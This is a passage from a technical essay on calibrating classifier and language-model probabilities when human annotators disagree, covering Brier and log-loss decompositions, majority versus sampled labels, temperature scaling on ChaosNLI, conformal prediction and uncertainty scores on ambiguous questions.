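reliability = Σ (n_k/N)(f_k − P_k)²

resolution = Σ (n_k/N)(f_k − f)²

uncertainty = f(1 − f)

Despite its name, reliability is a penalty for miscalibration, so it is zero for a calibrated model. Resolution is subtracted because separating likely cases from unlikely ones improves the score. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, derives the parts from three sets of forecasts: the originals, a recalibrated set that replaces each forecast with the observed frequency in its group, and a constant forecast of the base rate. Reliability is how much the Brier score falls when the recalibrated forecasts replace the originals. Resolution is how much it falls when the recalibrated forecasts replace the constant forecast, and uncertainty is the score of the constant forecast.

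The figures below are expected values for four models on the 1,000 messages, of which 900 have p* = 1 and 100 have p* = 0.6.

| Probabilities for "refund" | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 for all | 0 | 0 | 0.0384 | 0.0384 | 0.168 |
| 1 for clear, 0.6 for ambiguous | 0 | 0.0144 | 0.0384 | 0.0240 | 0.067 |
| 1 for clear, 0.9 for ambiguous | 0.0090 | 0.0144 | 0.0384 | 0.0330 | 0.098 |
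| 1 for all | 0.0016 | 0 | 0.0384 | 0.0400 | infinite |

Both rules give a better score to the model that outputs p* than to the perfectly calibrated model that always outputs 0.96. They also score the third model better than the 0.96 model, even though the third model's probabilities are 30 points too high on every ambiguous message. The third model at least distinguishes the two kinds of message, and recalibration would lower its Brier score to 0.024.

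The lowest possible expected Brier score here is 0.024. Murphy's uncertainty term is higher, at 0.0384, because it is the score of someone who knows only the base rate. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) uses a split that includes the minimum as a separate term. For any proper loss, the expected score is the sum of miscalibration, grouping loss and the irreducible uncertainty given the input. For the 0.96 model, the Brier score splits into 0 + 0.0144 + 0.0240 and log loss into 0 + 0.101 + 0.067. Recalibration can reduce only miscalibration, which is already zero here. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) proves that Murphy's split also extends to every strictly proper rule.

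Estimating the parts from data requires enough forecasts in each group. If every forecast has a different value, each group contains one label, and its observed frequency is 0 or 1. The recalibrated forecasts then match the labels exactly, so even a model that outputs p* appears to have perfect resolution, and its whole Brier score appears to come from miscalibration. Evaluators usually put similar forecasts into bins to avoid this. Siegert notes that the parts given by Murphy's formulas then no longer add up exactly to the Brier score, but that they do if they are computed as differences between scores.

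### One label per input is enough to compare models

We can find out which of two models has the better expected score without knowing p*. The floor is the same for both models on any given input, so subtracting one score from the other cancels it and leaves, in expectation, the difference between their excess penalties. A single sampled label gives an unbiased estimate of that difference, and averaging over many inputs makes the estimate precise.

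Comparing the models on a single message can still be badly misleading. When an ambiguous message gets the label "refund", the Brier penalty is 0.0016 for the 0.96 model and 0.16 for the model that states p*, so the 0.96 model looks far better. This happens on 60% of the ambiguous messages. On the other 40%, the penalties are 0.9216 and 0.36, and the gap in favour of p* is more than three times as large. Over the 1,000 messages, the model that states p* has the lower total penalty unless 20 or fewer of the 100 ambiguous ones get the label "no refund". The expected number is 40, and the chance of 20 or fewer is below one in ten thousand.

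Smaller tests are less reliable. With 90 clear and 10 ambiguous messages, the model that states p* has about a 5% chance of losing, which happens if fewer than two of the ambiguous messages are labeled "no refund", and about a 12% chance of tying, which happens if exactly two are. Dai and colleagues make the general point that a comparison on a finite test set depends on which labels were drawn.

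With a fixed annotation budget, an evaluator can estimate the average score difference most precisely by collecting one label per input, provided that extra inputs cost nothing. If k labels are spread over k/m inputs, with m labels each, the variance of the estimate is (mB + W)/k, which is smallest at m = 1. Here B is the variance across inputs of the expected difference, and W is the average variance caused by the draw of the label. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, proved a related result for accuracy. When the budget is large enough, collecting one label per input is a better way to identify the better of two classifiers than taking a majority vote over several labels on fewer inputs. They conjecture that the same holds for small budgets, and a numerical search over nearly five billion configurations supports this.

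A model fitted to single labels also approaches the right target. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) fitted the temperature of an image classifier on 5,000 small photographs, each labelled by about 51 people. Minimising log loss on one randomly chosen annotation per photograph gave a temperature of 3.17, compared with 3.18 using all the annotations. The ECE, measured against sampled annotations, was 1.53% with one annotation per photograph and 1.51% with all of them. This works only if the annotation is drawn at random. For a message with p* = 0.6, the majority label would always be "refund", so log loss would be lowest at a probability of 1 instead of 0.6.

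A single label can't show which predicted probability is right for a particular input. If the label is "refund", a prediction of 0.96 for "refund" scores better than 0.6, whether the true probability is 0.6 or 0.99.

### Scores that are best at the extremes

A simpler scheme would pay a model the probability it placed on the observed label: 0.6 if it said 0.6 and the label is "refund", and 0.4 otherwise. This is the linear score. Its expected value is

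p*q + (1 − p*)(1 − q) = (1 − p*) + (2p* − 1)q

which is a straight line in q. If p* is above one half, the line rises all the way to q = 1, and if p* is below one half, the best choice is q = 0. At p* = 0.6, stating the truth earns 0.52 and stating 1 earns 0.60. Gneiting and Raftery therefore reject the linear score as improper "despite its intuitive appeal". On the 1,000 messages, it puts the model that always says 1 first with 0.960, ahead of the model that states p* with 0.952.

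Absolute error, |q − label|, is one minus the linear score, so it has the same defect. Hoessly shows that it isn't strictly proper, because every forecast has the same expected error when p* = 0.5. The example with p* = 0.6 shows that it isn't even proper.

*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) compares a model's probabilities with the judgements of 100 annotators per text using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences over all options. The paper describes this distance as a proper scoring rule. With two options, it equals |q − p*|, so when p* is known it is lowest at q = p*. But a scoring rule has to work from a single outcome. When a single label replaces p*, the distance becomes one minus the probability assigned to that label, which is one minus the linear score. Lower values are better, yet at p* = 0.6 the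 expected distance is 0.48 for a model that assigns the true probability and 0.40 for a model that assigns 1.

When each text has several labels, the result depends on how many there are. A model minimises its expected absolute distance from the annotators' observed share by reporting the median of that share, and its expected squared distance by reporting the mean, which is p*. If p* is 0.9, five annotators all choose the more common answer 59% of the time, so the median share is 1 and a model minimises its expected absolute distance by reporting 1. With 100 annotators, the median share is 0.9. Absolute distance therefore works as intended on data like that of Baan and colleagues, but it can favour overconfident models on datasets with only a few labels per text.

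No proper rule has the total variation distance as its excess penalty. Gneiting and Raftery cite a 1971 result by the statistician Leonard Savage that, for two outcomes, a symmetric excess penalty from a proper rule must be a multiple of (q − p*)². Squared distance is the obvious replacement. With two options, it ranks the forecasts for any one input in the same order as absolute distance, and its expected value is still lowest at p* with any number of labels.

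*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* also lists KL divergence as a proper scoring rule because it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. This reason isn't sufficient, since total variation distance has the same property. But KL divergence does pass the test that total variation distance fails. When a single label replaces p*, KL(p* ‖ q) becomes log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability q assigns to that label.

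## Which label should the probability match when people disagree?

A stated probability should match the event its user wants to predict, and annotators' answers can describe several different events. Suppose the hundred readers of the double-charge message are a fair sample of a large population that splits 60 to 40. The right probability for "refund" then depends on the event:

| Event | Label that tests it | Right probability |
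|---|---|---|
| One random reader sees a refund request | One reader's answer | 0.60 |
| Most of five random readers see one | Majority label from five annotators | 0.68 |
| Most of 100 random readers see one | Majority label from 100 annotators | 0.97 |
| The sender wants a refund | The sender's own answer | Unknown without data on senders |

The two majority rows follow from the binomial distribution. Adding annotators moves the probability that the majority vote matches the more common reading towards 1, even though readers disagree as much as before. A calibration test that uses majority labels therefore rewards extreme probabilities on ambiguous messages and penalises a model for stating 0.6.

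### How majority labels distort a calibration test

ChaosNLI, a dataset that Nie, Zhou and Bansal published in 2020, shows how much people can disagree. Its annotators did a task called natural language inference, in which they read a context and say whether a statement about it is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. The dataset has 100 answers for each of 3,113 items, chosen because no more than three of the five original annotators had agreed on them. Given the context that a man running a marathon talks to his friend, all 100 annotators called "There is a man running" correct. On other items, they split almost evenly. When the context was an elderly woman crafting a design on a loom, 35 called "The woman is sewing" correct, 34 called it incorrect and 31 chose neither.

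In 2022, Baan and colleagues tested an oracle on about half of these items. The oracle gives each answer a probability equal to the share of annotators who chose it, so no model could describe the annotators better. Its ECE against majority labels was 0.25. RoBERTa, a small text classifier that picked the majority answer 74% of the time, had an ECE of 0.14 and so looked better calibrated. The oracle's top answer is always the majority label, so its accuracy is 100%, but its average probability for that answer is only 0.75, and the ECE is the difference between the two. The oracle's ECE would be zero only if it gave every majority answer a probability of 1.

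Temperature scaling then cut RoBERTa's ECE from 0.14 to 0.03, but its mean total variation distance from the human shares fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. Sampling noise can account for at most about 0.06 of this distance. Baan and colleagues chose the temperature on the test items themselves, so these results show temperature scaling at its best. Scaling removed some of the largest errors but also left fewer items on which the model was almost exactly right. On average, the model was more certain than the annotators before scaling and less certain afterwards.

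Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, found the same reversal between a model trained on ChaosNLI's majority labels and one trained on the full label shares. On new items, the model trained on majority labels had a lower majority-label ECE (0.036 against 0.098), but the model trained on shares was much closer to the annotators, with a KL divergence of 0.136 against 0.226.

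The majority label can also change with the choice of annotators. *Can Large Language Models Capture Dissenting Human Voices?* (Lee, An and Thorne, 2023) reports that 22% of the labels in ChaosNLI changed when Nie, Zhou and Bansal replaced the original labels with the majority of 100 answers per item. The rate would be lower in an ordinary dataset, since ChaosNLI consists of items with narrow majorities.

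### Does calibration capture disagreement on its own?

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Capture Human Disagreement Distributions by Calibrated Networks for Natural Language Inference*, argue that a natural language inference model already captures how people disagree, as long as it is calibrated. They calibrated models with temperature scaling or with label smoothing, which trains a model on targets that move a fixed amount of probability from the majority answer to all answers equally. The models' probabilities matched the shares of people who chose each answer about as closely as those of earlier methods did, so they conclude that developers can avoid collecting many labels per item.

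Their conclusion doesn't follow from the definition of calibration, which constrains only averages. In practice, whether it holds depends on how one measures closeness to the annotators' distribution. *Capturing Label Distribution* (Zhang, Gong and Choi, 2021) found that temperature scaling cut a RoBERTa model's KL divergence from the annotators from 0.548 to 0.281 on one part of ChaosNLI and from 0.799 to 0.324 on the other. But they chose the temperature that made the model's average entropy match the annotators', which requires knowing how much people disagree. The scaled model was also no longer confident about any item, even those on which the annotators were unanimous.

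Kohli tested whether a model's probabilities are more spread out on items where people disagree more, by correlating the entropy of those probabilities with the entropy of the shares of people choosing each label. The correlation was 0.643 for the model trained on the shares. For the model trained on majority labels, it was 0.487 before temperature scaling and 0.491 after. Such a small change is expected, because temperature scaling divides all scores by the same number. With two options, this never changes which of two items has the more extreme probability, and with three options it changes the order only a little.

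Label smoothing did no better, with correlations between 0.446 and 0.489 at five strengths. On the most ambiguous third of items, the strongest smoothing brought the model slightly closer to the annotators than training on shares did (KL divergence of 0.143 against 0.167). On the clearest third, it left the model more than twice as far from them (0.265 against 0.121).

Results on online abuse are more favourable to calibration. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026) compared calibrating an existing model with training on the annotators' shares, using models that grade the severity of cyberbullying, and repeated the comparison on datasets about abuse and irony. Calibration achieved most of the possible improvement in matching the shares, and training on them added a small further gain. This is compatible with Kohli's results, because a model can get much closer to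 the shares just by having the right average level of uncertainty. Wang and colleagues' claim holds for that average, but one fitted number can't identify which inputs should have more uncertain predictions.

### Why majority labels select too low a temperature

Fitting the temperature to majority labels makes even the average probability wrong. Suppose a model gives "refund" a probability of 0.8 on a group of messages, and 60% of readers label each message "refund" while 40% don't. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability to 0.94. Because the majority label is always "refund", the log loss against majority labels falls from 0.22 to 0.06, and it keeps falling as the temperature approaches zero. Against sampled labels, the same change raises the expected log loss from 0.78 to 1.17. That loss is lowest, at 0.67, when the temperature is about 3.4 and the model's probability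 is 0.6.

A real calibration set also contains inputs on which the model disagrees with the majority. These raise the fitted temperature, but it is still too low. Tao and colleagues, who fitted the photograph classifier's temperature to single annotations, prove this assuming the model gives majority answers on ambiguous inputs more probability than their true share. The proof doesn't cover a model that is already too cautious on those inputs.

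Tao and colleagues illustrate the problem with artificial data, in which points on a plane form three clusters. The outer two are unambiguous. In the middle cluster, a random annotator would choose one class with probability 0.7 and another with 0.3, so the majority label is always the first. They trained a small network on majority labels and then fitted its temperature to the same kind of label. The fitted temperature was 0.62, which makes probabilities more extreme. The majority-label ECE fell from 3.25% to 1.11%, while the ECE against sampled labels rose from 6.26% to 9.64%. If the clusters are equally large, a network that always gave its answer a probability of 1 would have a sampled-label ECE of 10%, so the scaled network was nearly as overconfident as one that is always certain. Two other standard methods, Platt scaling and histogram binning, gave sampled-label ECEs of 9.70% and 9.65%.

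The same thing happened with real annotators. On the photographs, Tao and colleagues got a temperature of 2.03 and a sampled-label ECE of 4.29% with majority labels, compared with 3.18 and 1.51% with all the annotations. On ChaosNLI, they tested two text classifiers with several combinations of method and labels. Dirichlet calibration, the more flexible method in the table, computes each option's new score as a weighted sum of all the raw scores plus a constant.

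| Method | Labels used to fit it | Sampled-label ECE, RoBERTa-Large | Sampled-label ECE, DeBERTa-v3 | Log loss, RoBERTa-Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 27.79% | 35.97% | 1.384 |
| Temperature | majority | 10.55% | 11.63% | 0.886 |
| Dirichlet | majority | 11.55% | 12.69% | 0.889 |
| Temperature | smoothed majority | 4.16% | 2.65% | 0.873 |
| Temperature | one random annotation per item | 2.82% | 3.20% | 0.862 |
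| Temperature | all 100 annotations | 3.22% | 3.45% | 0.862 |
| Dirichlet | all 100 annotations | 2.57% | 3.19% | 0.839 |

The choice of labels matters far more than the choice of method. With majority labels, the more flexible method does slightly worse than temperature scaling because it fits the wrong target more closely. As with the photographs, one random annotation per item works as well as all of them for fitting a temperature. In all eight combinations of dataset and model that Tao and colleagues tested, the two ECEs differed by at most 0.6 percentage points. The developer of a decision model could therefore keep one random annotator's answer for each input, instead of a majority vote, and calibrate the model on ambiguous inputs without paying for extra annotations.

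Replacing majority labels with single annotations cuts RoBERTa-Large's sampled-label ECE by almost three quarters, but its log loss falls only from 0.886 to 0.862. By Zhang and colleagues' figures, the average entropy of the human shares is about 0.65, and no model can have a lower expected log loss than that. The avoidable part of the loss therefore falls from about 0.24 to 0.21, and to 0.19 with Dirichlet calibration. After these changes, the model is nearly calibrated on average, but its probabilities on individual items are still far from the annotators' shares.

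When only majority labels exist, Tao and colleagues smooth them by the average probability the model gives to the other answers. This worked well on ChaosNLI, but it fails if that probability is a poor guide to human disagreement. For one classifier of skin images, the method gave a temperature of 3.98, compared with 2.68 from the full label distributions, and reduced the ECE only from 17.0% to 15.5%.

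People annotated the photographs and ChaosNLI, but Tao and colleagues generated the annotations for the skin images from estimates of how often doctors confuse one condition with another. Every skin image of a condition therefore has the same label distribution, however clear or blurred it is. All the models are small classifiers with fixed labels, and none of them generates text. The bias towards low temperatures comes from the log loss, so it also applies to the scores of a large language model or a decision model, but its size may differ.

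### Prediction sets have the same problem

Some systems return a set of answers instead of probabilities. A doctor might want a list of skin conditions that contains the right one in 90% of cases. Conformal prediction produces such lists by including every answer whose probability is above a threshold. The threshold is set on labelled examples so that the list contains the label as often as required. This guarantee holds however accurate the model is, but only for the kind of label used to set the threshold.

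When readers split 60 to 40 on a group of messages, the list containing only "refund" always includes the majority label but includes a random reader's answer only 60% of the time. Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, measured this gap on skin conditions, using ranked lists of possible diagnoses from several dermatologists. They set the threshold using the top-voted diagnosis, aiming for 72% coverage. Coverage of the dermatologists' opinions fell short by 10% on average.

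They solve this by turning the experts' rankings into a probability for each condition, drawing labels at random from those probabilities, and setting the threshold on the drawn labels. With one draw per image, the 72% guarantee holds again. Several draws make the result more stable, but the proof guarantees only 44%, because it doubles the permitted error rate from 28% to 56%. In their experiments, actual coverage stayed close to the target.

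### Why annotators disagree

Matching a model's probabilities to the share of annotators who chose each label is useful only if those shares measure the right thing. Annotators may disagree because a text has several readings or because their values differ, but also because some of them were careless or made a mistake.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, tested how much disagreement comes from sentences having more than one reading. They built AmbiEnt, a set of 1,645 inference items for which linguists had written out the possible readings, and showed ambiguous ones to nine crowdworkers each. Given the context "I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car" and the statement that the cat was not hit, seven workers chose "neither" and two chose "incorrect". When the context began with "I'm worried" instead, all nine chose "neither", and when it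 began with "I'm sorry to share that", all nine chose "incorrect". Across all the ambiguous items, this kind of rewording raised agreement from 0.12 to 0.67 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The 7–2 split therefore doesn't come from different views about cats. On average, 93.7% of the workers accepted every true reading of a sentence when they saw the readings written out. That figure may be somewhat too high, since they also accepted 46.7% of the distractors, which were machine-translated paraphrases. Liu and colleagues also selected these items for their ambiguity, so we can't tell from the rise in kappa how much of the disagreement in an ordinary dataset comes from ambiguity.

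Suppose a text has several possible meanings and each reader must pick one. The share of readers who pick a given meaning is the right target for predicting another reader's answer, but it can differ from the share of senders who intended that meaning.

A forced choice can also hide doubt, so agreement among annotators doesn't prove that a text is clear. In ChaosNLI, uncertain annotators were told to pick the best category and warned that a low estimated accuracy might disqualify them, so they had a reason to choose the answer they expected others to give. Suppose a hundred readers of a message each think there is a 60% chance that the customer wants a refund. If each picks the more likely answer, the share of "refund" labels is 100%, even though nobody is certain.

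Annotation mistakes make clear texts look ambiguous. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators labeled 500 ChaosNLI items and explained each label in a sentence. At least a month later, the same annotators judged all the explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them. A label counted as an error if all the annotators who had given it no longer accepted their own explanations for it. By this test, 129 of the 878 labels (15%) were errors, counting each label once per item.

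In one item, the context said that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents, and the statement was that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose "neither", one chose "correct" and one chose "incorrect". The last two later rejected their own explanations, which left only the "neither" labels. A model that gave "neither" a probability of 0.95 would have been 45 points above its original 50% share of the labels and 5 points below its revised share of 100%.

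Errors explain only part of the disagreement on these items. Removing them lowered the average number of different labels per item from 1.76 to 1.50 and raised agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, a scale similar to kappa, from 0.35 to 0.50. Agreement reached 0.69 when Weber-Genzel and colleagues kept only explanations that at least two of the other three annotators accepted. Some of the increase in agreement may be due to persuasion, because the annotators had read each other's reasons by then. The judgments of four annotators, most of them students of computational linguistics, also can't show how often the crowdworkers behind the 100 votes were wrong. Some crowdworkers may have been wrong about the woman at the loom, since working at a loom is weaving, and some of the 35 who called it sewing may not have known the difference.

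Carelessness is easier to model. If a fraction c of annotators choose between two options at random, a true share p turns into

(1 − c)p + c/2

With c = 0.1, a share of 0.6 becomes 0.59, which hardly matters, but a share of 1 becomes 0.95. A model that matches such labels perfectly will never assign a probability above 0.95, even to a reading that no careful reader would doubt. That limit is correct if the model is meant to predict what the next annotator will click, but too cautious if it is meant to judge what the message means.

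People's values still differ even when they all read the text carefully and interpret it the same way. In Bisharat and colleagues' data, five annotators graded each of 9,553 comments as mild, moderate or severe cyberbullying, or as not cyberbullying. All five agreed on only 4.1% of the comments. Bisharat and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the subjectivity of the task rather than to vague instructions, because the annotators worked from a written rubric with examples.

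Baan and colleagues (2024) use Paul Röttger and colleagues' distinction between prescriptive annotation, where everyone applies one set of rules, and descriptive annotation, where people give their own views. Under prescriptive annotation, they write, the data contains no uncertainty by definition, so any disagreement is someone's mistake and a probability near 1 can be right. This holds only if the rules settle each case. A rubric that leaves annotators divided on 96% of comments probably doesn't settle each case, although with five crowdworkers per comment, some of the splits may be due to carelessness.

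When values differ between groups, the overall share of people who choose a label may not match the share in any group. Bisharat and colleagues looked for this in a dataset on irony that records each annotator's gender. A model that predicted the overall shares matched both men's and women's answers better than a model trained on majority labels, but the gap in performance between the two groups didn't shrink. A model given only the comment has to produce the same probability for both groups, so to do better it also needs information about whose judgement it is predicting.

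### How precisely annotators measure a share

If n randomly chosen annotators label an input, the observed share who choose a given label has a standard error of √(p*(1 − p*)/n), where p* is the true share. For p* = 0.6, the standard error is 0.22 with five annotators, 0.11 with 20 and 0.05 with 100. Getting within 5 percentage points of the true share 95% of the time would take about 370 annotators.

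Most datasets have three to five annotations per text, which is too few to tell which texts are ambiguous. Five annotators will all agree on about 9% of messages whose true split is 60 to 40. Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues (*CROWD-CALIBRATOR*, 2024) trained a hate speech classifier on the share of annotators who chose each label, with one to five annotators per text. The classifier still gave high probabilities to many texts on which the annotators had disagreed. Adding annotators reduces the standard error of the estimated split quickly at first and then slowly. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026), which measures how polarised annotators are, found little improvement beyond about 20 annotators per item.

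Tao and colleagues' success with a single annotation per item is consistent with this, because they fitted one temperature to the labels of about 1,500 ChaosNLI items, and random errors largely cancel out over that many items. But adding annotators doesn't correct for asking the wrong people. Asking a thousand members of the public would give a very precise estimate of the share of the public who choose a label, but it wouldn't show how the billing staff would answer.

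### One probability with two interpretations

Baan and colleagues (2024) point out that researchers evaluate the same model probabilities in two ways. Some treat them as the model's confidence in its answer and measure expected calibration error (ECE). Others treat them as a prediction of how people's labels vary and compare them with the distribution of human labels for each input. If a model spreads its probability evenly over all the answers, the first group concludes that its prediction is unreliable, and the second concludes that people disagree.

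The two interpretations give the same number if "correct" means matching a random reader and the model accurately estimates the share of readers who choose each label. For the double-charge message, both are 0.6. If "correct" means matching the majority of 100 annotators, the confidence should be 0.97 while the share is still 0.6, so a single probability cannot represent both. Baan and colleagues recommend using the model's probabilities to represent human variation and training a separate component to predict the model's errors. Their main reason is that standard training fits a model to observed labels and gives it no way to represent uncertainty about whether its predictions are correct. A model trained on one annotation per text can at best learn how labels vary across similar texts.

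Khurana and colleagues built a system with two such parts. One model learns majority labels, and a second estimates how a crowd would split. If their probabilities are far apart, the system declines to answer. For hate speech, the second part combines small models of individual annotators who had each labelled more than 2,000 texts. For inference, it learns from the share of ChaosNLI annotators who chose each label. The system was about as good as existing methods at deciding when to abstain on hate speech, and better on inference.

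The distance between the two models can be small even when the answer is unclear, since both may assign a probability of 0.5. Khurana and colleagues therefore also tried adding the first model's entropy to the distance, so that the system abstains in that case as well. But if the estimate of the crowd is good enough to judge the first model's probabilities by, a user who wants to know how people would split could use that estimate instead of the first model's probabilities.

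### When a fact settles the answer

Some questions have a definite answer that the annotators are only guessing at. The sender of the double-charge message either wants a refund or doesn't, and a skin lesion either is cancerous or isn't. For these questions, the probability should match how often the label turns out to be correct, regardless of how many people believe it.

If readers split 60–40 on whether a message asks for a refund, the probability that the sender wants one could be almost anything. Suppose half of all senders want a refund, and each reader independently guesses right 60% of the time, whatever the sender wants. If 60 of 100 readers say "refund", the odds in favour are (0.6/0.4)^(60 − 40), or about 3,300 to 1, which is a probability above 0.999. Real readers aren't independent, because the same words can mislead them all. If a phrase usually misleads most readers, the probability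 may even be below one half. Only data on what senders wanted can distinguish these cases.

Data on the true answer can be hard to get. Stutz and colleagues note that determining a patient's actual condition would usually take invasive and expensive tests, so medical datasets rely on doctors' opinions. Their corrected prediction sets therefore guarantee coverage of the diagnoses that experts would give, not of the patient's actual condition.

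A hospital with biopsy results for a few hundred lesions could use dermatologists' votes as an input instead of a target, by fitting a curve that predicts how often lesions are cancerous from the share of dermatologists who suspect cancer. Biopsied lesions tend to be those that looked suspicious, so the curve may be wrong for other lesions. A company predicting whether customers want refunds can avoid this problem by asking a random sample of them what they wanted.

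## Can a probability show whether the question is ambiguous or the model ignorant?

A single probability cannot show whether the question is ambiguous or the model ignorant. Suppose a model gives "refund" a probability of 0.6 for two different messages. Readers split 60 to 40 on the first, the double-charge message, so the model's uncertainty is aleatoric. The second, "Please reimburse me", is clear to every reader but contains a word the model never learned, so the uncertainty is epistemic.

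The two messages call for different actions. For the double-charge message, the company has to ask the customer what they want or accept that it will often guess wrong. For the second message, the company needs a dictionary or a better model. Asking that customer to clarify would waste their time, because the message is already clear.

Calibration tests can't distinguish an ambiguous question from an ignorant model either. Suppose a model gives "refund" a probability of 0.6 for each of 1,000 messages, and each message has one sampled label. If p*, the true probability of "refund", is 0.6 for every message, about 600 labels will be "refund". If p* is 1 for 600 messages and 0 for the other 400, exactly 600 labels will be "refund". In both cases, the model is calibrated and its expected Brier score is 0.24. No model could get a better expected score in the first case, but a model that understood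 the messages would score 0 in the second.

### Questions with one right answer

Researchers have proposed many scores for detecting when a language model is likely to be wrong, and usually test these scores on questions with a single correct answer. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Illusion of Certainty* why the scores do well on such questions. They measure a model's epistemic uncertainty by KL(p* ‖ q), the part of the expected log loss that the model could avoid. If only one answer is correct, p* is 1 for that answer, and the KL divergence is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives that answer.

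Computing the KL divergence between the correct answer and the model's probabilities requires knowing the correct answer, but the entropy of the model's probabilities is a good substitute. When entropy is high, the model gives no answer a high probability, including the correct one. For example, if it gives two options probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the KL divergence is at least −ln 0.6 ≈ 0.51, whichever option is correct.

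Low entropy is a less certain sign, because a model can be confident and wrong. But each confident error has a high log loss, so a model with a low average loss can't make many of them. Suppose a model has an average log loss of 0.2 and assigns a probability of at least 0.99 to one answer on half of all questions. When that answer is wrong, the correct one has a probability of at most 0.01, so the loss is at least 4.6. Such errors can occur on at most 0.2/4.6 = 4.3% of all questions, which is 8.7% of the confident ones.

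### Why the model's probabilities aren't enough

Both arguments assume that one answer has a true probability of 1. Without that assumption, the same prediction can be perfect or badly wrong. If a model gives "refund" 0.6 and "no refund" 0.4, the KL divergence is 0 when p* for "refund" is also 0.6, 0.51 when every reader says "refund", and 0.92 when every reader says "no refund". The entropy of the prediction is 0.673 in all three cases. Any other score computed only from these two probabilities is also the same in all three cases.

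Tomov and colleagues prove this for any number of options. For a given prediction q, the KL divergence is zero if p* equals q. If instead the only correct option is the one to which q gives the lowest probability, the KL divergence is at least ln K, since the lowest of K probabilities is at most 1/K. No function of q can distinguish these two cases, because q is the same in both.

To interpret the entropy of a model's prediction, we need to know from some other source how much ambiguity to expect. If every question were about a fair coin, p* would always be 0.5, and we could compute the KL divergence from q alone. It would be 0 for a model that gives 0.5 and 0.51 for a model that gives 0.9. High entropy would then be a sign of a good prediction, whereas on trivia questions it is a sign of a bad one.

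Combining several models doesn't remove the problem. The usual measure of their disagreement is the mutual information, which is the entropy of their averaged prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. Suppose one model gives "refund" a probability of 1 and another gives it 0. Their mutual information is ln 2, the highest possible value for two options. But if readers are evenly split between the two options, the average of 0.5 is right. The disagreement shows that each model is wrong by itself, but it doesn't reliably measure the error of the average.

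### Testing the scores against counts from Wikipedia

To test their theory, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with known answer distributions. They built two datasets, MAQA* and AmbigQA*, from existing collections of questions with several answers. A language model first reworded each question to ask for a single answer, as in "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?", and picked a keyword. Tomov and colleagues then searched English Wikipedia for passages containing both the keyword and one of the listed answers. A passage can mention Steve Jobs and Apple without saying that he founded the company, so another language model checked whether each passage stated the fact.

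Each answer's p* was the share of passages supporting it. For the fire triangle, 31 passages supported heat, 32 fuel and 25 oxygen, which gives probabilities of about 0.35, 0.36 and 0.28. Tomov and colleagues discarded questions if any answer had no supporting passage, which left 468 in MAQA* and 2,553 in AmbigQA*.

They tested six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters and compared each uncertainty score with the KL divergence from the counts. The table shows the range of concordance across models. Concordance is the chance that, of two questions, the one with the higher score also has the higher KL divergence, so guessing gives 0.5. TriviaQA is a standard set of questions with one answer each. Semantic entropy is the entropy of sampled replies after grouping those with the same meaning.

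| Score | TriviaQA | MAQA* | AmbigQA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Change after seeing a suggested answer | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Small network reading the model's internal states | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |

Tomov and colleagues call performance on ambiguous questions near-random. That is true for MAQA*, but 0.67 on AmbigQA* is clearly better than chance. Many AmbigQA* questions have one dominant answer, so they resemble trivia questions. The scores got worse as the entropy of p* rose, and on the most ambiguous questions a higher score went with a smaller error.

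The problem was worse in more capable models. Between the smallest Gemma 3 model (1 billion parameters) and the largest (27 billion), the concordance of semantic entropy rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA*. Tomov and colleagues suggest that a small model has often learned none of the answers, so its replies vary because they are guesses, whereas a large model has learned several, so its replies can vary because they are all correct. Models tuned to follow instructions usually gave the same answer every time, even to questions with several correct answers, so a score based on variation has little to measure.

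### Are the counts true probabilities?

A count of passages measures how often Wikipedia's authors mention a fact. Tomov and colleagues use it as p* because an ideal model with unlimited training data would reproduce the frequencies in its training text. In their tests, models came closer to the counts for facts that Wikipedia mentions more often. Counts from two other large text collections produced similar distributions, so the counts are reproducible, but they could still be the wrong target. Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models approach such counts as their training data grows.

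Passage counts give the wrong probabilities if the event of interest is that a reply is correct. Asked to name one princess in the film *Frozen*, a model can correctly reply "Elsa" (188 passages) or "Anna" (91 passages). A model that always replies "Elsa" is never wrong, but Tomov and colleagues compare it with a p* of 0.67 for "Elsa" and 0.33 for "Anna". They also replace its zero probability for "Anna" with 0.01, so its KL divergence is about 0.9. A model would get the same penalty for giving the only correct answer to a trivia question a probability of about 0.4. The experiment therefore counts some harmless preferences for one correct answer over another as ignorance.

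The counts are also a poor guide to questions such as which medication to take for type 2 diabetes, the opening example Tomov and colleagues use. The number of passages that mention a drug may not match the share of patients for whom it is the best choice.

Tomov and colleagues checked whether noise in the counts could explain their results. Treating p* as uncertain brought the scores even closer to chance. This check addresses noise in the counts, but it can't show that they measure the right thing. The proof about the two meanings of q doesn't depend on the counts.

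### Several right answers raise the scores, and missing context lowers them

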